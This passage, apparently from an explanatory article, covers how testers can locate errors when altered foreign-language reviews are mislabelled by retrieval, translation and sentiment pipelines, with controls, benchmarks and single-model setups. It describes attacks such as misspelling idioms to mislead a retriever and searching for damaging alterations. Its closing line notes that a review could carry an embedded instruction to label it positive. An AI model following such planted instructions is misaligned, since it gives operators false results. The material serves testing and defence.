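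Training on misleading explanations made the model more resistant to them but less able to use correct ones. For French, the translation rating rose from 0.7 to 1.8 when the explanation gave the opposite meaning, but fell from 2.5 to 2.2 when it gave the correct meaning. Some of the gain came from more training on idioms, because training without any explanations also raised the first rating from 0.7 to 1.1.

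Suppose a Finnish customer writes that the money went "kankkulan kaivoon" (to waste), and the retriever in a sentiment pipeline supplies the meaning "to good use". The English translation may then be that the money was put to good use, which the classifier will correctly label positive. The error comes from the retriever, which supplied a false meaning, and the translator, which used it. An attack could cause this by misspelling the idiom so that the retriever finds the wrong entry, even if the translator would have translated the misspelled idiom correctly by itself.

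To separate the two, a tester can save the material retrieved for the original and altered sentences, then swap it:

- **Original sentence, new material:** if the label is now wrong, the change in retrieved material is enough to cause the error.
- **Altered sentence, old material:** if the label is still wrong, the error doesn't depend on the new material, and the translator and classifier need checking as before.

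Both combinations may produce the wrong label. Sometimes neither will, because the error needs the altered sentence and the new material together. The swap also works poorly if the attack replaced the idiom itself, since the old explanation no longer applies.

It also helps to run the altered sentence twice more, once with no retrieved material and once with a correct explanation. WMT's 2025 terminology task used similar controls, giving translation systems no terms, the proper terms or random ones. According to the *Proceedings*, proper terms consistently improved the translations, while random ones helped less. If the task had compared proper terms only with no terms, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from choosing the right terms.

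### Whether newer translators resist altered text

Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, found that recent multilingual translators and language models handled many kinds of noise, such as spelling errors, far better than older translators did, even when the old and new models performed about equally well on clean text. The open models they tested had received no training designed specifically to make them robust. Attacks that swap letters were among the most effective against older translators, but may therefore expose far fewer errors in recent ones.

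Informal language remains difficult to translate even when its spelling is corrected. *Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts* (2026) gives two Chinese sentences expressing disappointment with an event, one formal and one in social media style. A translator rendered the formal sentence well in Japanese but lost the slang and tone of the other. In a sentiment test, losing the tone can matter more than misspelling a name.

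RoCS-MT, a WMT test set, could help distinguish these problems because it pairs Reddit posts with versions in standard English. If a translator fails on both versions, unusual spelling and grammar are probably not the cause. The 2025 edition also marks each non-standard feature, so a tester can see which ones cause errors.

The benchmark by Zouhar and colleagues uses texts whose meaning is hard to translate, rather than texts with noise. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 15% to 23% of them, depending on the checker, compared with 1% to 2% for the older translator NLLB. Contributors chose the texts without seeing either model's output, so they did not pick texts because these models had failed them. GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate on these difficult texts doesn't show how often it fails on ordinary ones.

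Searching for difficult text can still lower a strong model's scores, as Kalikman and colleagues found with Gemini 3 Flash, although odd English may explain part of the drop. Resistance to random typos is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist an attack that tries many alterations and keeps the most damaging.

Running ACT's old sentences through a new translator is also not enough, because ACT selected them for their effect on Marian or mBART50. A low success rate could mean only that the new translator has different weaknesses. The tester needs to run a new search against the current translator and give any older translator used for comparison the same number of attempts.

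### One model that translates and classifies

An operator can also use a single language model to classify the sentiment of a French review and return only the label. There is then no translation to inspect, and the model may not have translated anything internally. If an altered review gets the wrong label, nobody can tell from the label alone whether the error was in interpreting the French or in classifying the sentiment.

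Asking the model to write an English translation before the label makes some errors visible, but it also changes the task. The model can then use both the source text and the translation to choose the label, so a mistranslation may lead to a wrong label where the model would otherwise have chosen the right one. Translating first may also help the model pick up details it would have missed. If the label comes first, the translation can't have influenced it, so an error in the translation is weaker evidence of why the label was wrong.

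The language models that Kara-Isitt and colleagues tested often changed a post's label when they read the post in their own English translation. A test that requires a translation may therefore find very different errors from those in a service that returns only a label.

*Translate, then Detect* compared ways of detecting toxic posts and found that conventional classifiers generally outperformed language models asked to judge the text, especially in languages with little training data. In six of seven cases involving such languages, translating a post and giving it to a conventional classifier worked better than asking a language model to judge the translation. Training language models specifically for translation could make toxicity detection less accurate in these languages, so using one model for both tasks does not necessarily improve results.

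To investigate a one-model pipeline, a tester can run each sentence in three ways:

1. Ask for the label alone.
2. Ask for a translation and then the label in one response.
3. Ask for the translation, then start a new conversation and ask for the label with only the translation visible.

The tester should run each version several times, because the labels can also vary between runs. If only the third version gives the original label, the model probably understood the review well enough to translate it but mislabelled it when it saw the source. If only the third version gives the wrong label, the translation may have lost something that the model could still read in the source. These patterns suggest where the error is, but readers still need to check the translation.

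The tester can repair a single word here too, for example by changing "légère" to "sombre" in the "bleak" review, and then have the model continue from the corrected translation. If the label becomes negative, the mistranslation influenced it. If it stays positive, the model may be relying on the English or misreading the corrected French.

Using the same model to translate a review and classify it can hide errors, as it does when a model grades its own translations. A different classifier or a human reader is a more independent check. The review could also contain an instruction to label it positive, which the model might translate correctly and then follow.
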